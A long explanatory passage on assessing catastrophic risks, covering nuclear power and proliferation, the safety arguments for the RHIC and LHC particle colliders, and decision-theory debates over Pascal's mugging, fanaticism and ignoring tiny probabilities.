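Nuclear power's link to nuclear weapons could matter more than any accident. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

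Replacing all the world's nuclear power with gas would cause about 8,000 more deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill 400 million people, nuclear power would break even with gas if it raised the yearly probability of such a war by 1 in 50,000 (8,000 divided by 400 million). The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the yearly risk of a catastrophic nuclear war at about 0.25%. If civil nuclear power were responsible for even 1% of that risk, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevents by replacing gas. The equivalent share for coal is about 7%.

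Nobody has a good estimate of that share. The largest arsenals came from military programmes that began before commercial nuclear power, and closing a reactor in Germany does not shrink them. The weapons risk is therefore a weak reason to close reactors in countries that already have bombs or show no sign of wanting them. It is a much stronger reason not to help new countries build enrichment plants, even if their reactors would replace coal.

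Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, but Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. Judging by deaths, a country should close its coal and gas power stations before its working reactors. The case for building new reactors depends more on cost, since wind and solar power kill about as few people as nuclear power. The estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, while Makarin and colleagues estimate that recent Chinese reactors cost about $2 billion each. If wind, solar and storage could replace a reactor without keeping any coal or gas station open longer, most of the safety argument for keeping the reactor would disappear.

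## Particle colliders and odds that rest on an argument

Reactors have melted down often enough for engineers to check their forecasts. A few physics experiments have raised fears of an accident that would destroy the Earth, and nobody can learn the odds of that from experience. The odds have to come from an argument, which might be wrong.

Physicists first faced this problem at Los Alamos in the 1940s, when they asked whether an atomic explosion could start a chain reaction that would burn the atmosphere or the oceans. According to legend, they calculated the odds at just under three in a million and went ahead. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent traces the number to a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck. She reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped the tests if the odds had been any higher.

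The Los Alamos analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, contains no such figure and nothing from which to derive one. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect burning nitrogen to spread the reaction, but noted a "distant probability" that it could spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up and that it was far too large. Compton apparently never disowned the number, so Kent infers that he thought such a risk roughly acceptable. A risk of that size would have meant some 7,000 expected deaths among the about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, without counting future generations.

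### Strange matter and the survival of the Moon

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists had suggested that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. Critics feared that RHIC would make a small lump of it, called a strangelet, which would absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until it turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across.

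In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for this disaster and explain why they doubt each one.

1. Strange matter must be stable in bulk. Nobody has found any.
2. Very small lumps must last long enough to come to rest. Theory suggests that surface effects make them fall apart.
3. The lumps must have a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly, like an ordinary nucleus.
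4. Gold collisions must be able to make such lumps. The collisions are so hot that physicists compare this to making an ice cube in a furnace.

Under a model thought to greatly overestimate the danger, one collision in 10⁴⁶ would produce a typical negatively charged strangelet. RHIC was expected to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of producing even one would be about 2 in 10³⁵.

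Physicists also looked for places where similar collisions already happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without converting the Moon into strange matter.

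A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet it makes flies off at high speed and may break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams, however, meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. To use the Moon to bound the risk, Jaffe and colleagues had to assume that collisions produce strangelets at a range of speeds, including some slow enough to survive.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, made worst-case assumptions about how strangelets form. They assumed that only nuclei as heavy as gold make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. Under these assumptions, the Moon's survival is not evidence that colliders are safe, so they considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas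 that forms new stars and later make those stars explode.

If p is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, the figures used by Dar and colleagues imply about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p extra stellar explosions a year in a typical galaxy. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. They allowed half of these, or 0.0025 a year, to come from strangelets, which limits p to 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years gives at most a 2 in 100 million chance of making a dangerous strangelet.

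Their argument also has a loophole. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC but decay in space long before a star formed around it. The table compares the bounds.

| Evidence | Collisions assumed to be equivalent to RHIC's | Bound on catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Moon | Gold on iron, at lower energy | 2 in 1 million |
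| Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Moon | Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful bound |
| Supernovae | Gold on gold, at RHIC's energy | 2 in 100 million |

### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The same calculation gives 60,000 for the Moon bound of 1 in 100,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues that if people are averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths.

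The physicists made some careless claims about these bounds. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but a risk equal to their bound would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review described bounds as weak as 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A risk of 1 in 5,000 would mean 1.2 million expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues removed the remark after Kent objected, but he understands that the US government had already approved the experiments based on the first version.

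For comparison, Kent uses British policy on nuclear waste, which called for operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed group until it was below 1 in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill about five people. That is 5 expected deaths per million years. Dividing by the world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The supernova bound, at 2 in a billion a year, is about 2 million times higher. Kent adds that counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years would tighten the limit to 1 in 10²² a year.

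Kent's scaling is open to question. The waste limit caps the risk to each exposed person, and a 1 in a million chance of global destruction would expose each person to that same risk. Kent's much lower figure follows only if the limit should shrink as the number of people at risk grows. His limit is also far stricter than cost-benefit analysis would require. At $14.2 million per statistical life, 6 millionths of a death is worth about $85, so a collider at Kent's limit would need to produce only $85 of net benefit a year to justify the risk to people now alive.

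Some people at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and at Brookhaven considered a looser test, which would accept an artificial extinction risk if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent puts the natural risk at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year, and the supernova bound falls within that range. He objects that the existence of one risk doesn't justify adding another. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year wouldn't be justified by the fact that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway.

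De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A better reply is that the bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent himself stresses that the evidence is consistent with a risk of zero, and that on current theory the risk is exactly zero. Jaffe and colleagues say they never needed the argument from the Moon's survival, because established physics already excludes the disaster. The unlikely assumptions under which the cosmic-ray bounds fail wouldn't make RHIC any more likely to produce a strangelet.

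Kent calls this position defensible, but says the laboratory first made a different case to the public. He is right that the bounds alone weren't reassuring enough. Someone who trusts the theory has much better grounds for confidence, so the dispute is about how far to trust it.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Whether RHIC was worth running depends on its benefits as well as its risks, so the bounds and the theory are not enough to settle the question. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, tried to account for the benefits in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Parson's *The Big One* (2007) reviews his attempt.

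Posner valued RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3% a year, they came to about $400 million more than the project's $1.7 billion cost. He doubled the 6 billion deaths from a strangelet disaster to allow for future generations and valued each life at $50,000, for a loss of $600 trillion. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the project's life. Including it turns the $400 million net benefit into a $100 million net loss. On these inputs, the project breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 13 million a year.

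Parson finds the inputs too flexible to support a conclusion. Posner divided the usual value of a life by 100 for probabilities below 1 in a million, and Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. Posner also suggested elsewhere in the book that the benefits might be close to zero. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs.

| Change to Posner's inputs | Expected loss from catastrophe | Net value of RHIC |
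|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | −$100 million |
| Chance of 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | +$390 million |
| Lives valued 100 times higher | $50 billion | −$50 billion |
| Both of these changes | $1 billion | −$600 million |
| Benefits of $200 million a year and no risk | $0 | About $0 |

Posner's probability is the weakest input. He chose a figure between the Brookhaven and CERN bounds, so he treated the highest risk the evidence allowed as the likely risk. Parson says Posner should have used a later Brookhaven bound of 1 in 500,000 a year. But Jaffe and colleagues give that bound for RHIC's whole ten-year life, which is 1 in 5 million a year, the figure Posner used.

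Parson credits the exercise with making people ask what a collider is for, but thinks the decision will really depend on whether they prefer prudence or the bold pursuit of knowledge. That seems too pessimistic, because the numbers can also help with the smaller decision of whether to wait. At a 3% discount rate, delaying a project with a net benefit of $400 million by a year costs about $12 million. If Posner's expected loss of $500 million were even roughly right, a year of further checking would be worthwhile provided it had a decent chance of showing whether the danger was real. Kent had similarly proposed more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious preliminary experiments, before the full programme.

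### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A safety report can estimate the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include model error, the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to the total:

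P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things happening together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the odds of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the odds are 1 in 10,000. The total is

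(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

The total risk in the example, about 1 in 10 million, is roughly 100 times the argument's own figure of 1 in a billion, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 800. Lowering the argument's figure further would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Using those odds instead of 1 in a billion still gives a total of 1 in 10 million.

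Ord and colleagues use several kinds of evidence to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The supernova argument has around 30 steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Physicists may well be more careful than the average author, but they also make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

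The RHIC safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. It did not account for the anthropic shadow, which matters more here than for nuclear war because nobody would survive to see a bad outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion still held.

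The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, 1 in 10,000 in the example, is the hardest figure to justify. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be, and use 1 in 1,000 in their own example. It can't be derived from the argument, because it applies only if the argument is flawed. Counting past experiments doesn't help much either. If 1,000 new kinds of experiment had left the world intact, the rule of three would still allow a risk of up to 3 in 1,000 for the next one, even ignoring the anthropic shadow.

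If a safety argument fails, the odds of catastrophe are better estimated from the evidence that remains. Even if the supernova calculation contains a mistake, strange matter must still meet all four of the conditions that Jaffe and colleagues list. If each has a 1 in 10 chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance of meeting all four is 1 in 10,000. Those chances are invented, and most physicists would put them much lower. But the calculation shows that a flawed proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, since the conclusion would still be true despite many possible mistakes.

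A second argument can reduce the figure further. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is 1 in 10,000, this case adds 1 in 10 billion to the total risk. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also ruin the second, it adds 1 in 100 million. So it matters a great deal whether the arguments rely on the same theory, or even the same experts.

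Ord and colleagues answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody can suggest how dropping a pencil would end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists have proposed ways they could end the world, however unlikely. A separate question is whether anyone may ignore odds this small, and Pascal's mugging raises it more sharply.

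### The Large Hadron Collider

People who feared CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) mostly feared that it would make black holes. Two protons colliding there have about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, and under Einstein's theory of gravity they can't make a black hole. But if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make microscopic ones. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has directly observed.

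Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if black holes made at the LHC did not decay. Cosmic rays would also make such black holes, most of them electrically charged at first. Charged ones would slow down and stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. Neutral ones made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the LHC could stay. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes, which would then destroy the star.

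The final step depends on the distance at which gravity begins to behave normally. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would not grow dangerous within the lifetime of the Solar System. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers observe to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case is left.

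*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official review, adopts this argument. It estimates that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ across the visible universe. By the rule of three, the Earth's survival alone would allow a risk of up to 3 in 100,000 per programme, or 240,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. The Sun's survival would allow up to 24 expected deaths. The evidence from other stars is far stronger, and it mostly avoids the anthropic shadow, because we could have seen them explode and survived.

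Ord and colleagues praised the use of several arguments, since each covers cases in which an earlier one fails, but they still thought CERN needed to do more. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a specific argument for it. A low figure still seems reasonable because a flaw in one part of the case would leave the other parts standing, unless the same mistake could undermine them all.

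The LHC started high-energy collisions in 2010 and discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Ware (2026) reports in *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030* that it has now closed for a planned four-year upgrade. Sixteen years without a catastrophe put an upper bound of about 19% on the yearly chance of one. Counting collisions instead of years doesn't help, because the upgrade is meant to produce many more of them. If the upgraded machine made ten times as many collisions as the old one, the record would still be compatible with near-certain disaster. The record also couldn't rule out a black hole growing slowly inside the Earth.

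Physicists can learn much more from a collider's measurements than from its survival. The Moon argument rested on the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei. RHIC later collided copper, which is close to iron in mass, and Ellis and colleagues report that the same furnace model described the results. They say about 1,000 collisions of heavy nuclei would be enough for a first test of that model at the LHC. An operator can therefore check part of a safety argument early in a run and stop if the results don't fit.

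Colliders probably pass an expected-value test that counts only people now alive. If the net benefit is Posner's $250 million a year and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $14.2 million, the break-even probability of catastrophe is about 1 in 450 million a year. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound is some 2,000 times lower. But the example's total of 1 in 10 million, spread over ten years, is 1 in 100 million a year, more than four times the break-even probability, so a modest doubt about the argument could make colliders fail the test. Including Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would lower the break-even probability to about 1 in 6 quadrillion a year, which is below Tegmark and Bostrom's bound. The case for running a collider would then rest almost entirely on the theory that the catastrophe is impossible.

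A more powerful machine also needs a new safety analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) analyzes a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and rules out stable charged black holes. The strongest reason to postpone such a machine would be a plausible way for it to cause harm that can't be checked against evidence from cosmic rays.

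## Pascal's mugging and the limits of expected value

In an expected-value sum, a large enough harm outweighs any everyday benefit, however unlikely the harm is. A collider can therefore fail an expected-value test because of a catastrophe with odds of one in many millions. Some philosophers think this shows that the method stops working at very small probabilities, and their usual example is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

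### The mugger's offer

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Hardly anyone would believe him, but if there is any chance he is telling the truth, he only has to name enough victims for the expected deaths to outweigh the five dollars.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story with a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which at those odds is worth 100 expected days. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, so he hands over the wallet. The real Pascal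 had argued for religious belief because the possible reward was infinite. This mugger insists that his powers are finite, so mathematical doubts about infinity don't give Pascal a reason to refuse.

Baumann (2009) points out a trick in the dialogue. The mugger names the prize only after Pascal has committed himself to a probability. Pascal could have said that the more the mugger promised, the less he would believe him. But this would keep him from handing over his wallet only if the probability he assigned fell at least as fast as the promised prize grew, and Yudkowsky had already given a reason it might not.

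Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower starting probability the more information it takes to describe, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. But a short description can name an enormous number. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky uses Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high.

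Suppose each extra arrow takes ten bits to describe, which makes the threat 1,024 times less likely. Going from one arrow to two multiplies the victims by 282 billion, so expected deaths rise by a factor of 276 million. A third arrow makes the threat another 1,024 times less likely, but multiplies the victims by a number too long to write down.

### A thousand good trades

Pascal might decide never to act on tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this policy has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a slightly smaller chance of working, and then keeps offering similar swaps. In the original story, each trade cuts the chance by 0.1%, and after 50,000 trades it is below 1 in 10²¹.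 In the table, each trade cuts the chance by 1%.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1 in 152 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 23,000 |

Each trade seems worth making because it multiplies the expected years of life by 9.9, but someone who makes all 1,000 trades will almost certainly die that night.

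One response is to accept every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. It is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently greater good. Another response is to refuse a trade at some point, which they call timidity. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

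Giving up transitivity leaves people open to exploitation. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, might pay a penny for every swap and end up with the original ticket, about ten dollars poorer. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this option to others and focus on the first two.

Refusing a trade means that at some point no prize, however large, would make up for a 1% cut in the chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas argue against this with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone wouldn't accept a 9.9% chance instead, however many lives it could save. The first change replaces the prize with a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999, which is clearly better. Each further change saves ten times as many people in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case. After 1,000 changes, the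 raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who denies that this is better than the original raffle has to reject at least one of the changes, even though each seems an obvious improvement.

Accepting every trade also leads to problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic, even one who doesn't rank choices by expected value, can always construct a lottery like the St Petersburg one that they must prefer to each of its prizes. Whatever they won, they would pay a small fee to swap it for a new ticket. A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, so they would choose a one in a trillion chance of heaven over curing every disease.

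The same puzzle arises for harms. A 99% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, a 98% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse still, and so on. But if at most 8 billion people can die, the sequence has to stop after nine steps, when the chance is still over 90%. Reaching tiny probabilities this way requires stakes that can keep growing, such as the number of people who might live in the future.

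### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

In *In defence of fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that a chance of a large enough benefit, however small the chance, is better than a certain but modest benefit. He illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first pays for bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, and has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Fanaticism implies that the donor should fund the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

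Wilkinson finds this as hard to believe as most people do, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These errors are a good reason to distrust a feeling that the research is absurd, but they don't show that it is the better choice, since people who misjudge small probabilities may be wrong in either direction.

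Wilkinson therefore relies more on the problems with rejecting fanaticism. Suppose someone thinks there is an upper limit to how good the world can be. The more good there has already been, the closer the world is to that limit, and the less another happy life can add. That person might then have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing between two charities today. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism may even have to prefer the long shot while they are unsure about the past, although they know they would choose the safe option whatever they learned about it.

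Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible ways of rejecting it, and that the rest also raise problems for fanatics. If both sides face similar problems, Barrett sees little reason to give up the common-sense view.

### Putting a limit on utility

The usual way to refuse a trade within expected utility theory is to bound utility, so that it keeps rising with the size of a prize but never passes a fixed limit. Suppose the utility of x extra happy days is x / (x + 1 million). One extra day has a utility of about a millionth, and no prize has a utility above 1. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best possible offer is worth a ten-billionth of a happy day, so Pascal refuses.

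But a limit that low leads to strange choices between large prizes. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one coin toss gives either 10 billion years of happy life or an hour of misery. Another gives either 10⁸⁰ years of happy life or an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10 billion happy years is already very close to the limit, the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra years, so the first toss is better.

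Bounding the badness of harms has a more worrying effect. Suppose the disutility of D deaths is D / (D + 1 billion). Then 4 billion deaths have a disutility of 0.8, and 8 billion have a disutility of 0.89. Someone using this scale would be indifferent between the certain death of 4 billion people and a 90% chance that all 8 billion die. They would therefore risk the lives of the 4 billion survivors for slightly more than a 10% chance that nobody dies. Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on badness is less plausible than a limit on goodness, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

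### Ignoring small probabilities

An older proposal is to set a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker may ignore an outcome. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. The threshold stops the devil's trades once the probability falls below it.

A rule that ignores outcomes below some threshold of probability can give inconsistent results, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000, and a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year. An analyst who treats a meltdown as one outcome has to count it, but one who divides it into 100 equally likely kinds gives each a 1 in a million chance and can ignore them all. The result also depends on the time period, since a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 falls below the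 threshold but adds up to about 1 in 2,000 over a century.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that they call tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Dividing a meltdown into 100 kinds makes no difference, because their total probability stays the same. But the rule gives odd results near the threshold. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is just below the threshold, the rule ranks it no higher than a chance just above the threshold of creating a single life. By design, the rule also discards the worst outcomes, which a safety analyst most wants to know about.

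The philosopher Petra Kosonen has argued that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. This can happen because they ignore a risk at first but act on it after bad news. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The chance of both is 1 in 250,000, which is below the threshold at which the operator ignores risks, so the operator would sell the emergency equipment for a dollar. If the first failure happens, the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 500, and the operator would pay a large sum to get the equipment back, as they could have predicted when they sold it.

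A threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities also doesn't apply to many real decisions, because they involve small changes to a probability that isn't small. A treaty might reduce the chance of nuclear war over the next twenty years from 5% to 4.999%. Someone who wants to ignore tiny chances probably also wants to ignore such differences, but a general rule for doing so leads to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

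Suppose a programme has 1,000 equally likely outcomes. An adviser offers to add one unit of benefit to every outcome in exchange for removing 1,000 units from one of them. A minister who ignores anything that affects only 1 outcome in 1,000 will accept. If the adviser makes the same offer for each outcome in turn, the minister will accept each one as an improvement, but every outcome will have gained 1,000 units and lost 1,000, leaving the programme no better than before.

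In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that people may rationally be more or less willing to bet on long shots, but that the most complete forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. This seems a reasonable reading of the arguments, although it leaves a government free to choose almost any attitude in the cases where the choice matters most.

### Asking whether an outcome would be normal

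Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, keeps the idea of ignoring some risks but picks them by abnormality instead of probability. People may ignore an outcome if it would be very abnormal, meaning that, given their evidence, it would need much more explanation than its absence would.

Smith takes one example from the philosopher Dylan Balfour, in which a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, preventing a crucial negotiation and causing a nuclear war. In an expected-value calculation, this possibility might outweigh the distance and the prices. Smith says shoppers may ignore it, because a trip to the shops that ended in nuclear war would need a great deal of explaining. He also lets them take it into account, since he permits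 decisions by ordinary expected utility.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise three objections. The first is that Smith's theory can permit choosing an option that is never better than another and might be worse. Suppose one option has a utility of 1 whatever happens, while a second has a utility of 1 normally and −1 in some abnormal case. Anyone who ignores the abnormal case will think the options equal and might choose the second. Smith responds by using ordinary expected utility to break ties.

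They also object that people could ignore dangers that would be easy to deal with, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Smith replies that normality depends on the evidence. He thinks someone booking a holiday may reasonably ignore the disease if they have no symptoms and know of no tick bite. A known bite would make the illness easier to explain, so they might then have to consider it.

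Their last objection is that some dangers, such as high levels of radioactive radon gas in building materials, can be abnormal and still too severe to ignore. Smith says that a low average level isn't enough to make a high reading abnormal, but that thorough tests that found nothing would be enough, because someone would then have to explain why the tests were wrong. He accepts that his theory will sometimes let people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks it should.

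The reply about radon shows why the test is risky to apply to technologies. A reactor that had passed every inspection would also need a special explanation if it melted down, so the test might let its operator ignore the possibility, even though event trees exist to estimate the chance of such a failure. Smith's test works much better for the shopper, who has no mechanism to study and no easy way to reduce the risk.

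### Believing large claims less

Pascal could also go back to Baumann's point and lower the probability he gives the mugger's claim as the stakes rise. If a claim about N lives has at most a 1/N chance of being true, the expected number of lives is at most one, however large N is.

The economist Robin Hanson argued for such a rule on the grounds that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so anyone should start out thinking it very unlikely that they are in that position. Yudkowsky later objected that the rule would make people reject good evidence. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, evidence that is a trillion times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises that probability only to 1 in 10⁸⁸. A scientist who found strong evidence that humanity could affect that many lives would have to go on disbelieving it.

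In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger claims no magic powers and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. With Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that buying the drink would prevent extinction is worth 100 expected lives. The descendant can't dismiss the number of lives as a stranger's boast, because it comes from astronomy and biology.

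He can still give the answer that Ord and colleagues give about dropping a pencil. Unless he knows of a mechanism that makes buying the pint more likely to save humanity than refusing, the two chances cancel. Looking for such a mechanism seems the best practical way to tell a mugging from a small risk worth investigating, though it doesn't determine how much weight to give that risk.

### When risk aversion makes a catastrophe count for more

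The replies so far give less weight to unlikely outcomes. Many people would rather give unlikely disasters more weight, because they are averse to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this without changing how good or bad the outcomes are.

The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For a choice with a worse outcome w and a better outcome g that has probability q, the value is

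u(w) + r(q) × [u(g) − u(w)]

If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person might use r(q) = q², which gives less weight to the improvement, so they would value a 50% chance of a prize at a quarter of its utility.

Now apply this to a technology with a yearly benefit b and a chance p of a catastrophe that costs L. The worse outcome is b − L, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p, so the value is

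b − L + (1 − p)² × L = b − (2p − p²)L

When p is small, this is nearly b − 2pL. The catastrophe counts twice as much as in an ordinary expected-value sum, so the break-even probability halves. If r(q) were q¹⁰, the catastrophe would count about ten times as much as in the ordinary sum.

The same aversion to risk makes the mugger's promise much less tempting. With r(q) = q², a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of a prize gets a weight of 1 in 10³². But as Beckstead and Thomas note, a large enough prize can still outweigh that unless utility is bounded, so risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism. Risk aversion also makes Yudkowsky's threat to kill people more effective, because the threatened deaths count double.

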